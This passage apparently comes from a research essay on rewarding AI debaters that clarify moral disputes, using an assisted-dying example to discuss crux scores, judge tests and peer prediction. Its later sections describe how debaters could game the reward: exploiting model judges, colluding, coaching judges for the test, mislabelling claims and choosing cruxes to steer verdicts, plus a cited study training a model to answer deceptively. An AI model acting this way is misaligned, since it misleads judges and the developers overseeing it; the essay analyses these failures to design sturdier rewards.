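Suppose Ana, Ben and Dora each answer a questionnaire in private before the debate, and nobody shows their answers to the debaters or the judge. The judge takes one test before reading the debate and another afterwards. The tests could include questions like these:

| Task | Sample question | Good answer | Who can mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State each side's reasons | Write 100 words, as if you were Ben, on why you oppose the law. | Mentions pressure, including a patient's own wish to spare the family, and the objection to helping end a life that could last for decades | Ben, or people who share his view, without knowing who wrote it |
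| Predict a change of view | How confident would Ben be that the law should pass if it did not increase pressured requests? | About 0.65 | Anyone who has Ben's private answer |
| Sort the disagreements | Ana and Ben disagree about whether most wishes to die would fade after a year of good care. Could a study settle this? | Yes | One person from each side, who must agree on the answer |
| Apply the reasons to a new case | A patient with three weeks to live and no relatives freely asks to die. Would Ben allow it? Would Dora? | Ben would, but Dora would not | Anyone who has Ben's and Dora's private answers |

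The last question is the hardest to answer from slogans. Ben's objections to assisted dying were about pressure and about lives that could last for decades, and neither applies to this patient. Dora would still refuse, because she thinks a doctor must never intentionally end a patient's life. A judge who has learned only that both oppose assisted dying will expect both to refuse.

The test can also examine the judge's own reasoning. If the judge supports the law because the choice belongs to the person, the test might ask about a healthy adult who has freely wanted to die for years. The judge can get full marks either by accepting that this person should also be helped to die or by explaining why the case is different. The markers' own moral views could affect whether they consider the difference relevant, so this question also needs a marker from each side.

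Sorting questions are the hardest to mark neutrally, because the two sides may disagree about whether something is a question of fact. Leaving out the questions that markers disagree on would keep the scoring fair, but it would also remove some of the most difficult parts of the dispute.

Predictions are the easiest to score. Suppose the judge makes the following predictions about Ana's and Ben's credences in U, the claim that the law should pass:

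| | Judge's prediction before | Judge's prediction after | Private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if the law increases pressured requests | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ana, if it does not | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ben, if the law increases pressured requests | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ben, if it does not | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The judge's error on each line is the squared difference between the prediction and the private answer. The average error falls from 0.054 before the debate to 0.003 afterwards, so the gain is 0.051. At first, the judge thinks Ana will support the law and Ben will oppose it whatever the facts are. After the debate, the judge knows that each could change sides. The gain would be the same whether the judge ended up for or against the law. It also doesn't require Ana and Ben to move closer to agreement. The forecasters who argued about AI risk similarly came to understand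 each other's arguments without converging.

The private answers are imperfect because people can be wrong about how they would respond to new facts. If Ben were wrong about his own response and the judge predicted it correctly, the judge would lose marks.

Judges may also improve because they have seen the questions before. The second test should therefore use different questions of similar difficulty, which would also make it harder for debaters to prepare judges for particular questions. Researchers should randomly assign some judges to read statements that Ana and Ben wrote themselves, for as long as the other judges spend on the AI debate. If both groups improve equally, the AI debaters are no more helpful than the statements.

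### Passing as the other side

Writing as Ben is a version of the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in a post for Econlib (2011). Someone taking Caplan's test tries to pass as a believer in a view they reject, much as a computer tries to pass as a human in the original Turing test. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain conservative positions but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

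Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a larger and simpler version in Britain. They recruited 600 people, split evenly between the two sides of three disputes, and asked each for three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with these reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side.

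| Dispute | Writers | Share of their imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccination | Supporters | 54% |
| Covid-19 vaccination | Opponents | 54% |
| Brexit | Leave voters | 64% |
| Brexit | Remain voters | 66% |
| Veganism | Vegans | 71% |
| Veganism | Non-vegans | 71% |

The comparison with genuine reasons was important. When Brand and colleagues counted an imitation as a pass only if the raters chose "agree" or "strongly agree", vegans passed 32% of the time. But non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from other non-vegans, which they rated 4.5 out of 7 on average. A judge who wrote as Ben would need a similar comparison, because Ben might also be lukewarm about what other opponents of the law write.

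Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers also put them all in the first person and removed insults. For example, a remark about "idiots" who think vaccines will make them magnetic became a statement of the writer's own belief. This editing makes sense for a test of whether people know their opponents' reasons, but it hides any contempt that would have given an impostor away.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words about why they belonged to a party. Half wrote about their own party and half pretended to belong to the other one. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even when the writers claimed to belong to the readers' own party.

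These results make the test less useful in a reward, because if most judges can already pass as Ben before the debate, the debaters have little room to improve the judges' scores. The test may also be too easy. A statistical model correctly distinguished the real statements from the fake ones about 70% of the time, so the readers missed some differences. Caplan's version would be harder to pass because readers can ask follow-up questions. For example, Ben could ask the judge whether he would still object if the patient had only weeks to live.

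An imitation can also be convincing without containing a crux. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that people on the other side might give, and a writer could often take these from familiar talking points. A paragraph about vulnerable patients who feel pressured to die might satisfy both Ben and Dora, although pressure is a crux only for Ben. The judge should therefore get less credit for passing as Ben than for predicting when Ben and Dora would give different answers.

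If developers had a language model do the marking instead of Ben, someone would have to check its marks against those of people who actually hold the view. In May 2024, the researchers who ran the American experiment gave 48 of its statements to GPT-4, which accepted fake statements as real even more readily than people did. Current models may do better.

### Why not ask whether the judge understands?

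Judges may overestimate how well they understand the dispute, so asking them may be less reliable than testing them, though it would take much less work. People often think they know how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people about complex policies. When participants had to explain in detail how a policy worked, they realised they understood it less well than they had thought, and their views became more moderate. These effects did not appear when participants instead listed reasons for supporting or opposing the policy.

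The finding about moderate views has not held up well. In three later replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but none of the main effects on their political views was statistically significant. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in a replication database, lists another study, from 2023, in which people took more extreme positions when they put their understanding into words.

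For a reward based on understanding, the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding matters more than any change in their politics. An honest debater might show the judge that it is surprisingly hard to explain how a law on assisted dying would lead to pressure, and the judge might then report understanding the dispute less well than before. If the reward depended on the judge's own rating, this debater would lose to one who made everything seem simple.

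The test could also ask for a step-by-step account of how legalisation might increase pressured requests, since a judge who can list Ben's reasons may still have only a vague idea of how they work. A good answer might explain that once assisted death is an option, a patient who needs expensive care may feel obliged to justify staying alive, even if no relative mentions the cost. Ana could mark this answer as well as Ben could, because she can recognise a complete account of how something might happen even if she doubts that it will.

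People may also be poor judges of their success at imitating opponents. In the American experiment, writers predicted how many readers would believe them. Their predictions were right on average, but each writer's prediction was almost unrelated to how well that writer did. Readers' confidence was similarly unrelated to their accuracy.

### What human judges learned from AI debates

The best evidence that people learn something from AI debates comes from Carro and colleagues. Their paper on human and AI judges appeared in October 2026 and was accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The 507 human judges considered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose between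 two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| What the judges read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate about the same claims | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| A consultancy about the same claims | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate about related claims | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

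The first result is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the number of correct judges rose by only 15, from 38 to 53 out of 92. The judges in that group also happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, while those in the consultancy group started slightly above it. The two groups therefore ended only nine percentage points apart, a smaller difference than their changes suggest. Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate, so a consultant rewarded for the judge's confidence would have earned a reward without helping the judge answer correctly.

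A judge may reach the correct verdict without understanding the topic, simply by believing the more convincing debater. The test in the third row comes closer to measuring the ability Hills describes, which is to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. For example, judges might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. They would then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The debate doesn't mention the accident, but a judge who has learned that supersonic airliners were in service should be able to work out the answer.

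The data from Carro and colleagues do not establish their claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. In their own test, the final accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). They also point out that judges did about as well on related claims as on the claims the debaters had discussed, but the confidence interval for that comparison ran from 13 percentage points worse on the related claims to 15 points better. The benefit may have transferred completely or not at all, and a larger experiment would be needed to find out.

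All of these questions had factual answers. In a moral version, judges could read a debate about Ana and Ben and then predict what Ben would think about the patient with three weeks to live. Their predictions would be checked against Ben's private answer instead of the historical record. Predicting his answer would probably be harder than answering the question about the accident, because Ben's views don't all follow from a single fact.

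### Learning through discussion

Political scientists have long used before-and-after tests to study what people learn from discussing politics. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin, a random sample of the public completes a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in moderated groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. They then take the survey again. The surveys often include factual questions, and participants usually answer more of them correctly the second time. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend at one such event, America in One Room, while a control group answered the same questions without attending.

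A similar test for Ana and Ben could ask how the number of pressured requests changed in countries that legalised assisted dying. Anyone could mark the answers against published statistics, whatever they thought of the law. But a judge could learn all the statistics without finding out that Ben also objects to helping end a life that could last for decades.

Carro and colleagues added a much shorter discussion to some of their AI debates. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator to keep the conversation going. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, although this increase was not statistically significant after correction. After the discussion, it was 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1%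 after the discussion, also not a significant change.

Combining judgments without discussion looked more promising. When the researchers grouped individual judges and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. But voting only helps to choose an answer. If five judges vote on assisted dying, their votes will not show whether any of them could explain why Ben disagrees with Ana.

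## Combining the measures into a reward, and how it could be gamed

Training needs a single number at the end of each debate. For debaters who are supposed to clarify a moral dispute, that number has to reflect how much depends on the crux they found, whether they sorted the dispute correctly, and how much better the judge now understands it. One candidate is

R = 0.3Q + 0.2S + 0.5G.

Each term can be at most 1:

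- Q is the quality of the crux that the debaters present as the main one. It is the average of two shares. One is the share of Ana's and Ben's uncertainty about U that the answer should remove (their VOI as a percentage of its maximum, averaged over the two of them). The other is the share of their disagreement that it should remove (VOD divided by the present disagreement). A negative VOD counts as zero, so debaters earn less for a divergent crux but have no reason to hide it.
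- S is the share of the debaters' labels (empirical, evaluative or verbal) that a reviewer from each side accepts.
- G is the share of the judge's error in predicting Ana's and Ben's views that disappears between the test before the debate and the test after it.

For C, the claim about pressured requests, the two shares in Q are 0.21 and 0.67, so Q is 0.44. If the reviewers accept every label, S is 1. The judge's average error fell from 0.054 to 0.003 in the earlier example, so G is 0.94. The debaters' reward is then 0.80. The formula does not include the judge's verdict on the law.

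The weights are a choice. G has the largest weight because it is the hardest term to fake, since the judge has to answer questions the debaters have not seen. Multiplying the terms would stop a debater from neglecting one of them, but a single zero would then make the whole reward zero, and a model early in training would have little to learn from.

### Who supplies the numbers

None of the numbers should come from the debaters, who would have every reason to inflate them.

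| What the reward needs | Who supplies it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in U and in the crux, and in U given each answer | Ana and Ben, in private, before they read the debaters' arguments | They may misjudge or misreport how they would react |
| Decisions on the labels | One reviewer from each side | Both may overlook the same missing fact |
| Predictions before and after the debate | The judge | The judge may memorise answers |
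| Answers to mark the predictions against | Ana and Ben, in a private questionnaire | Their answers may not match what they would really do |
| Weights | The developers | No experiment can show which weights are right |

Training may involve many thousands of debates, too many for people like Ana and Ben to answer questions about each one, so developers would probably train a model to predict such people's answers. Debaters trained by reinforcement learning have already learned to exploit model judges, and they could exploit this model by naming cruxes that it overrates. Developers would need to keep collecting people's answers on a random sample of debates and comparing them with the model's predictions.

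People can also give false answers. To seem reasonable, Ben might say that evidence about pressure would change his mind, and no later event will show whether he was right about an evaluative crux. Economists have studied how to get honest answers in such cases. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts one of their methods, peer prediction, to language models. The method scores one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, predict another model's answer. The score is log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer). If all the participants start with the same expectations about one another's answers, honesty is an equilibrium (nobody gains by lying alone), and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score.

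To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. But the correlation between the scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and only 0.02 in the humanities. Moral opponents also start with different expectations. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case, which requires a large pool of participants and experts drawn from the same population. Asking many opponents of assisted dying would therefore be safer than asking Ben alone, although someone like Dora might then look like an outlier.

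*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can score objectively. Forecasters earn points by predicting other forecasters' judgments, such as how revealing they find a question or how insightful they find an explanation. Reviewers of a crux could likewise earn points by predicting how people on each side would rate it. This rewards knowing what others think, so it could favour a familiar crux over a better one that few people have considered.

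### When nothing settles U

CruxBench gives no credit for a crux that nobody can resolve. In a moral dispute, this rule would give every evaluative crux a zero, so debaters would learn to present all moral disagreements as factual. A reward for moral debates therefore needs a substitute for an outcome.

For evaluative cruxes, it can use conditional credences. Let F be the claim that the state may help to end a life that could last for decades, if the person freely wants to die. Suppose Ana's credence in F is 0.90. She says her credence in U would be 0.87 if she became certain of F and 0.17 if she rejected it. Ben's credence in F is 0.25, and his credence in U would be 0.60 and 0.20 in the same two cases. F then has a Q of 0.47, slightly more than C, so a debater would have no reason to prefer the factual crux just because someone can collect statistics about it.

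For empirical cruxes, real evidence can replace the hypothetical answers. If Ben reads a convincing study showing that legalisation does not increase pressured requests, and moves from 0.30 to 0.65 as he predicted, the change is worth 0.375 bits. If he moves only to 0.35, it is worth 0.008 bits, and C was hardly a crux for him. Training cannot wait years for new research, so developers could choose disputes on which good studies already exist and recruit people who have not read them.

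A single study can show either that pressured requests increase or that they don't, so it tests only one of Ben's two answers. Developers would therefore have to average over many disputes, like Dai and colleagues with their market scores, before concluding that a debater finds cruxes that change minds.

### What a credence in a moral verdict means

If moral claims are true or false, Ana's 0.80 can be read as her degree of belief that the law should pass. But expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts, and on their view there may be no truth for Ana to be 80% sure of.

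The number could represent how strongly she supports the law, but strength is different from certainty. Someone can be certain that a small lie was slightly wrong, yet unsure whether capital punishment is terribly wrong or not wrong at all. A single scale from weak to strong disapproval cannot represent both how wrong someone thinks an act is and how certain they are.

A better interpretation treats the credence as a prediction. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that she would support the law after hearing the best arguments on both sides and having time to think. This is a factual claim about Ana, so it is true or false whether or not moral claims are. VOI then measures how much the answer to a crux should reduce her uncertainty about whether she would support the law. The prediction has to assume balanced arguments and time to think, because someone might expect a clever speaker to talk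 them out of a view they do not doubt.

VOD is less meaningful on this interpretation, because Ana and Ben are each predicting their own judgment of the law rather than giving opinions about the same claim. The gap between their credences still shows how differently they expect to judge the law. But it makes no sense to ask what Ana would gain by adopting Ben's credence if he were right, since his credence is not about her.

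For this reward, a credence only has to describe the person whose view the judge is trying to understand. It should not be treated as evidence about the moral question. As moral realists may point out, a slave owner in 1790 could have been certain that he would support slavery after any amount of reflection and still have been wrong about slavery.

### Restating the question

Debaters could get the highest possible Q by rewording U. For example, they could offer as their crux the claim that helping these patients to die is justified, all things considered. Learning whether this was true would remove all of Ana's and Ben's uncertainty and disagreement, so Q would be 1. If the debaters explained the dispute as well as before, adding this crux would raise their reward from 0.80 to 0.97, even though the judge would learn nothing from it.

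The crux therefore has to be distinct from U and prior to it, meaning that someone could settle it without first settling U. CruxBench enforces this by requiring a crux to resolve before the ultimate question, and the crux's window closes at least three days earlier, so that it gets no credit for price movements caused by the ultimate question's resolution. Moral claims have no resolution dates, but reviewers can ask whether a sensible person could accept the crux and reject U, and whether another could do the reverse. Both are easy to imagine for C. Someone could think that pressured requests will increase and still support the law because of the suffering it prevents, or think that they won't and oppose it for one of Dora's reasons.

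F is a closer case. Ana accepts F but would oppose the law if it led to many pressured requests. Someone who rejects F and supports the law is harder to imagine, but a person might think that the state should play no part in such deaths and still want the law to let private doctors help. F therefore passes. The claim that helping these patients to die is justified, all things considered, would almost certainly fail.

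Some claims pass this test but explain nothing about Ana's reasons. An example is the claim that doctors who have worked under such laws regret it. Reviewers should also ask Ana whether she would give the claim as a reason when explaining her view to a friend.

An automatic limit on Q would be simpler. Developers could reject any crux that removed more than 90% of both people's uncertainty, but this would also reject correct cruxes in the rare disputes that do depend on one fact. Sending cruxes over the limit to a reviewer would be better than giving them a zero.

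### Paying for changed minds

A developer might replace G with something easier to collect, such as how far the debate moved the judge's credence in U. The reward, measured as KL divergence, would then be 0.71 bits for moving a judge from 0.5 to 0.95 and only 0.03 bits for moving the same judge to 0.6, regardless of which credence the arguments warranted.

If the arguments warrant a credence of 0.6, a debater who moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.95 worsens the judge's expected logarithmic score by 0.77 bits, calculated at the warranted credence. The debater would still be rewarded 0.71 bits, and on a moral question there is no answer key against which to check the judge's credence.

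In theory, VOI avoids this problem because it is an expectation, calculated from what the person believes before learning anything. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision. They prove that expected information equals the expected fall in uncertainty whenever both measures come from the same decision, as KL divergence and entropy do. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, argue that VOI (which they call mutual information) is best understood as an expected reduction in inaccuracy. They reject the usual view that it is a reduction in uncertainty, because someone can become less uncertain without being in a better position to know. All of this assumes that the judge updates correctly, but a judge swayed by vivid prose may become more certain and less accurate.

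Rewarding debaters after every turn makes the problem worse. Two cooperating debaters could move the judge's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and back again, earning a total of 0.60 bits even though the judge ends where they started. They could not plan on this if the judge updated correctly, because nobody can predict which way such a judge will move. The total reward would then average the same however they divided the evidence between turns. Frankel and Kamenica also show that valid measures are the only reward schemes that never give anyone a reason to withhold information.

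We can check part of this assumption without an answer key. If a judge updates correctly, their current credence should not predict which way it will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests this by recording a model's credence at the start and end of each reasoning step, then measuring how much the starting credence predicts the change. The score is the slope of that relationship, which should be zero. The paper treats a belief as the confidence that a model's output expresses, which another model rates from 0 to 1.

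They tested six models on forecasting questions, decisions about academic papers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so their views tended to harden in whichever direction they already leaned. The average score was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the value-laden Reddit posts. At the Reddit average, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves upwards by about 0.06 more per step than one that starts at 0.2. Telling the models to think critically reduced this tendency on forecasts but not on the Reddit posts. In debates between two copies of a model, the scores on value-laden questions were also mostly positive, but few were statistically significant.

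Developers could use the test to reject judges that merely become surer of what they already thought, but it would miss some bad judges. If debaters shifted every judge's estimate upwards by the same amount, the slope would be zero, although the average change would reveal the shift. If they misled half the judges upwards and half downwards at random, neither the slope nor the average change would reveal it. On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with worse predictions, but they could not confirm the link for decisions about papers, and nobody can test it on moral questions.

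The safer fix is to leave changes in the judge's view of U out of the reward, which is why G measures how well the judge predicts Ana and Ben. A debater who uses a misleading argument to move the judge up to 0.95 on U gets no reward for it, and scores lower if the judge now thinks that Ben has no serious objection.

### Choosing the crux to steer the verdict

A debater can influence the judge's verdict without saying anything false, just by choosing what to discuss. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and decides what to investigate, but must report the full result honestly.

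With no investigation, the judge always acquits, and with one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly.

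An AI debater that chooses the crux is in much the same position. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.30 in U and will recommend the law if that credence reaches 0.50. The debater can raise any one of three questions, and the judge will then learn the answer from the evidence.

| Question | Judge's credence afterwards | Chance of a verdict for the law | VOI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that settles U completely | 1 (30% chance) or 0 (70%) | 30% | 0.88 |
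| X | 0.50 (60% chance) or 0 (40%) | 60% | 0.28 |
| Z | 0.90 (20% chance) or 0.15 (80%) | 20% | 0.30 |

A reward for informativeness favours the first question, which gives some protection, but a question like that is rare in moral debates. When choosing between X and Z, the debater can triple the chance of a verdict for the law while giving up only 0.02 bits.

R does not reward verdicts, so it gives the debater no reason to prefer X and hardly any reason to avoid it. A model may favour one side because of its earlier training. Fact-checking would not help, because every statement in the debate could be true.

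The best fix is to stop either debater from controlling the agenda. Each side should submit its own list of cruxes, and the judge should hear about every crux above a set value, or a random sample if there are too many. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results also suggest a way to detect steering. In their prosecutor example, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits, but thinks guilt and innocence equally likely when she convicts. If a debater's judges often favour one side barely and the other firmly, developers should look at how that debater chooses its cruxes.

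### Paying debaters together or against each other

If both debaters receive R, neither gains by hiding the crux, and each has a reason to correct the other's description of Ana or Ben. But they have no incentive to expose a flaw in a record that earns them both a high score. For example, they might agree that Dora's opposition depends entirely on pressured requests, because a dispute with one crux is easier to explain than one with three. This could happen without planning, since one model played both sides in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and two copies of a model may well make the same mistake.

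Peer prediction has a similar weakness. When one of four participants answered deceptively, the honest ones scored higher. When two or three did, deception scored higher with one expert model, although honesty could often still score higher with a smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely unsolved, and in a debate only two participants would have to collude.

Part of the fix is to give debaters credit for reporting that no single crux exists. Settling the claim about pressure would remove only 28% of Dora's uncertainty, while settling two of her three reasons would remove 57% and settling all three would remove all of it. Scoring the three claims as a set would give the debaters credit for describing her view accurately. Adding a claim never reduces the information in the set, so debaters could pad it, and the reward should therefore include a small penalty for each claim.

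The rest has to come from competition. The debaters could compete to name the better crux, with each writing one down before seeing the other's. Ana and Ben would give their credences for both cruxes, and each debater's reward would be its own Q minus its opponent's. The two rewards would add up to zero, so the debaters could not raise their total by colluding. Each would also have a reason to point out when the other's crux restated U or used a word in two senses.

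The judge should not decide this contest by saying which crux seems better. Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding whichever of two solutions a judge preferred, and reward hacking began sooner than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Ana's and Ben's credences are harder to influence, provided Ana and Ben state them before reading either debater's case. The judge could still help by naming the strongest check that would tell the two sides' accounts apart, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests. In a moral debate, that check might be a question for Ben.

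A purely zero-sum contest would reward debaters for naming cruxes and give them no reason to explain the dispute. A mixed reward could share the terms for sorting and understanding and make only crux quality competitive. Each debater would receive

0.2S + 0.5G + 0.3(own Q − opponent's Q).

If one debater names C and the other names E (the claim about how reliably doctors can tell which illnesses are incurable), their Q scores are 0.44 and 0.06. With the same S and G as before, the first debater earns 0.78 and the second 0.56. The second is still rewarded for helping the judge understand, but would have earned more by naming a better crux.

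This combination seems the most promising of the three, but mixing incentives can weaken them. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues allowed debates to end in a draw and got results no better than training the solver without an opponent. A shared term in the reward might have a similar effect if debaters could score well enough on it without criticising each other. The competitive term is also zero for both debaters when two copies of a model name the same crux, even if the crux is poor.

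### Teaching to the test

If a debater knows how developers test the judge's understanding, it can prepare the judge for the test. For example, it might tell the judge that Ben's credence would be 0.65 if pressured requests did not increase. The judge would then predict Ben's answer correctly without knowing why he gave it.

Developers should therefore write most of the questions after the debate and base them on cases that the debaters have not discussed. People from both sides should write these cases, since a debater could learn the habits of a single author. The questions also need to change during training, because over thousands of debates a debater may learn, for example, that the test usually includes a patient without relatives.

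Debaters can also game the labels. If they were rewarded on the S term alone, they would have an incentive to fill the record with easily classified claims, so the developers should fix the number of claims and require each to be a crux for at least one person. False labels are a more serious problem. A debater might present Ana and Ben's whole dispute as a factual question about pressured requests, because a judge who thinks statistics will settle everything has less to learn and may feel better informed. The shared-facts test is the best protection. If Ana and Ben still disagree after it, the label is wrong, and the debater who challenged it should get the credit.

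Checking empirical cruxes against later evidence creates the opposite temptation. A debater who doubts that a factual claim would change Ben's mind could reword it as a claim about values, which no study will test. For example, "legalisation increases pressured requests" might become "the law must protect people from pressure". To catch this, reviewers would have to check whether the two people disagree about the new claim. Ana and Ben both accept this one, so it cannot be a double crux.

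### Decisions still need verdicts

Legislators must eventually vote on assisted dying, and a hospital ethics committee may have to decide about a patient today. So a debater who explains the dispute very well but recommends nothing may seem to have avoided the hard part, which is deciding what to do.

Decision theory supports the objection up to a point. In one of Frankel and Kamenica's examples, someone must choose between two actions and should switch when their credence passes 0.5. News that moves them from 0.49 to 0.90 is valuable because it changes what they do, but news that moves them from 0.51 to 0.90 has no value for that decision because they would have done the same thing without it. By this standard, a debate that leaves a legislator's vote unchanged had no value for that vote, however much the legislator learned.

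But most real decisions offer more than two options. A legislator who understands that Ben worries about pressure can propose that doctors interview patients alone, or that the law exclude requests made to spare the family. Even if the legislator would have voted for the law anyway, these changes can make it better. A legislator who understands the dispute also knows which study to commission before the vote.

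It also helps to decide how sure someone should be before acting. If wrongly allowing assisted deaths would be twice as bad as wrongly forbidding them, a legislator should support the law only with a credence in U of at least two-thirds, so one with a credence of 0.60 should vote against it. Two people with the same credence can therefore vote differently because they disagree about which mistake is worse, and a verdict alone would hide this.

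The judge can still give a verdict, as long as it does not affect the debaters' reward. Whoever has to decide can then use both the verdict and the record. This does not fully answer the objection, because a model trained only on R would get no practice at making recommendations, and the ethics committee might want one. Developers would have to train that skill separately, and would again have to decide how to reward a moral recommendation without an answer key.

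### Whether anyone has tried it

No published study appears to have trained debaters on moral questions with a reward of this kind. Kenton and colleagues discuss earlier training experiments, which used reading comprehension and mathematics. They consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits of debate carry over to questions without a verifiable answer. In the experiments where debaters argued about contested or unfamiliar matters, researchers gave the models instructions, usually to win, but did not train them. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters that winning was the primary objective and forbade them to concede.

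A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that a reward for understanding may be hard to learn from. They gave a critic the answer key and trained it in two ways. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A debater rewarded through G would face a similar task, since it would have to convey an accurate picture of Ana and Ben to a judge who might not take it in.
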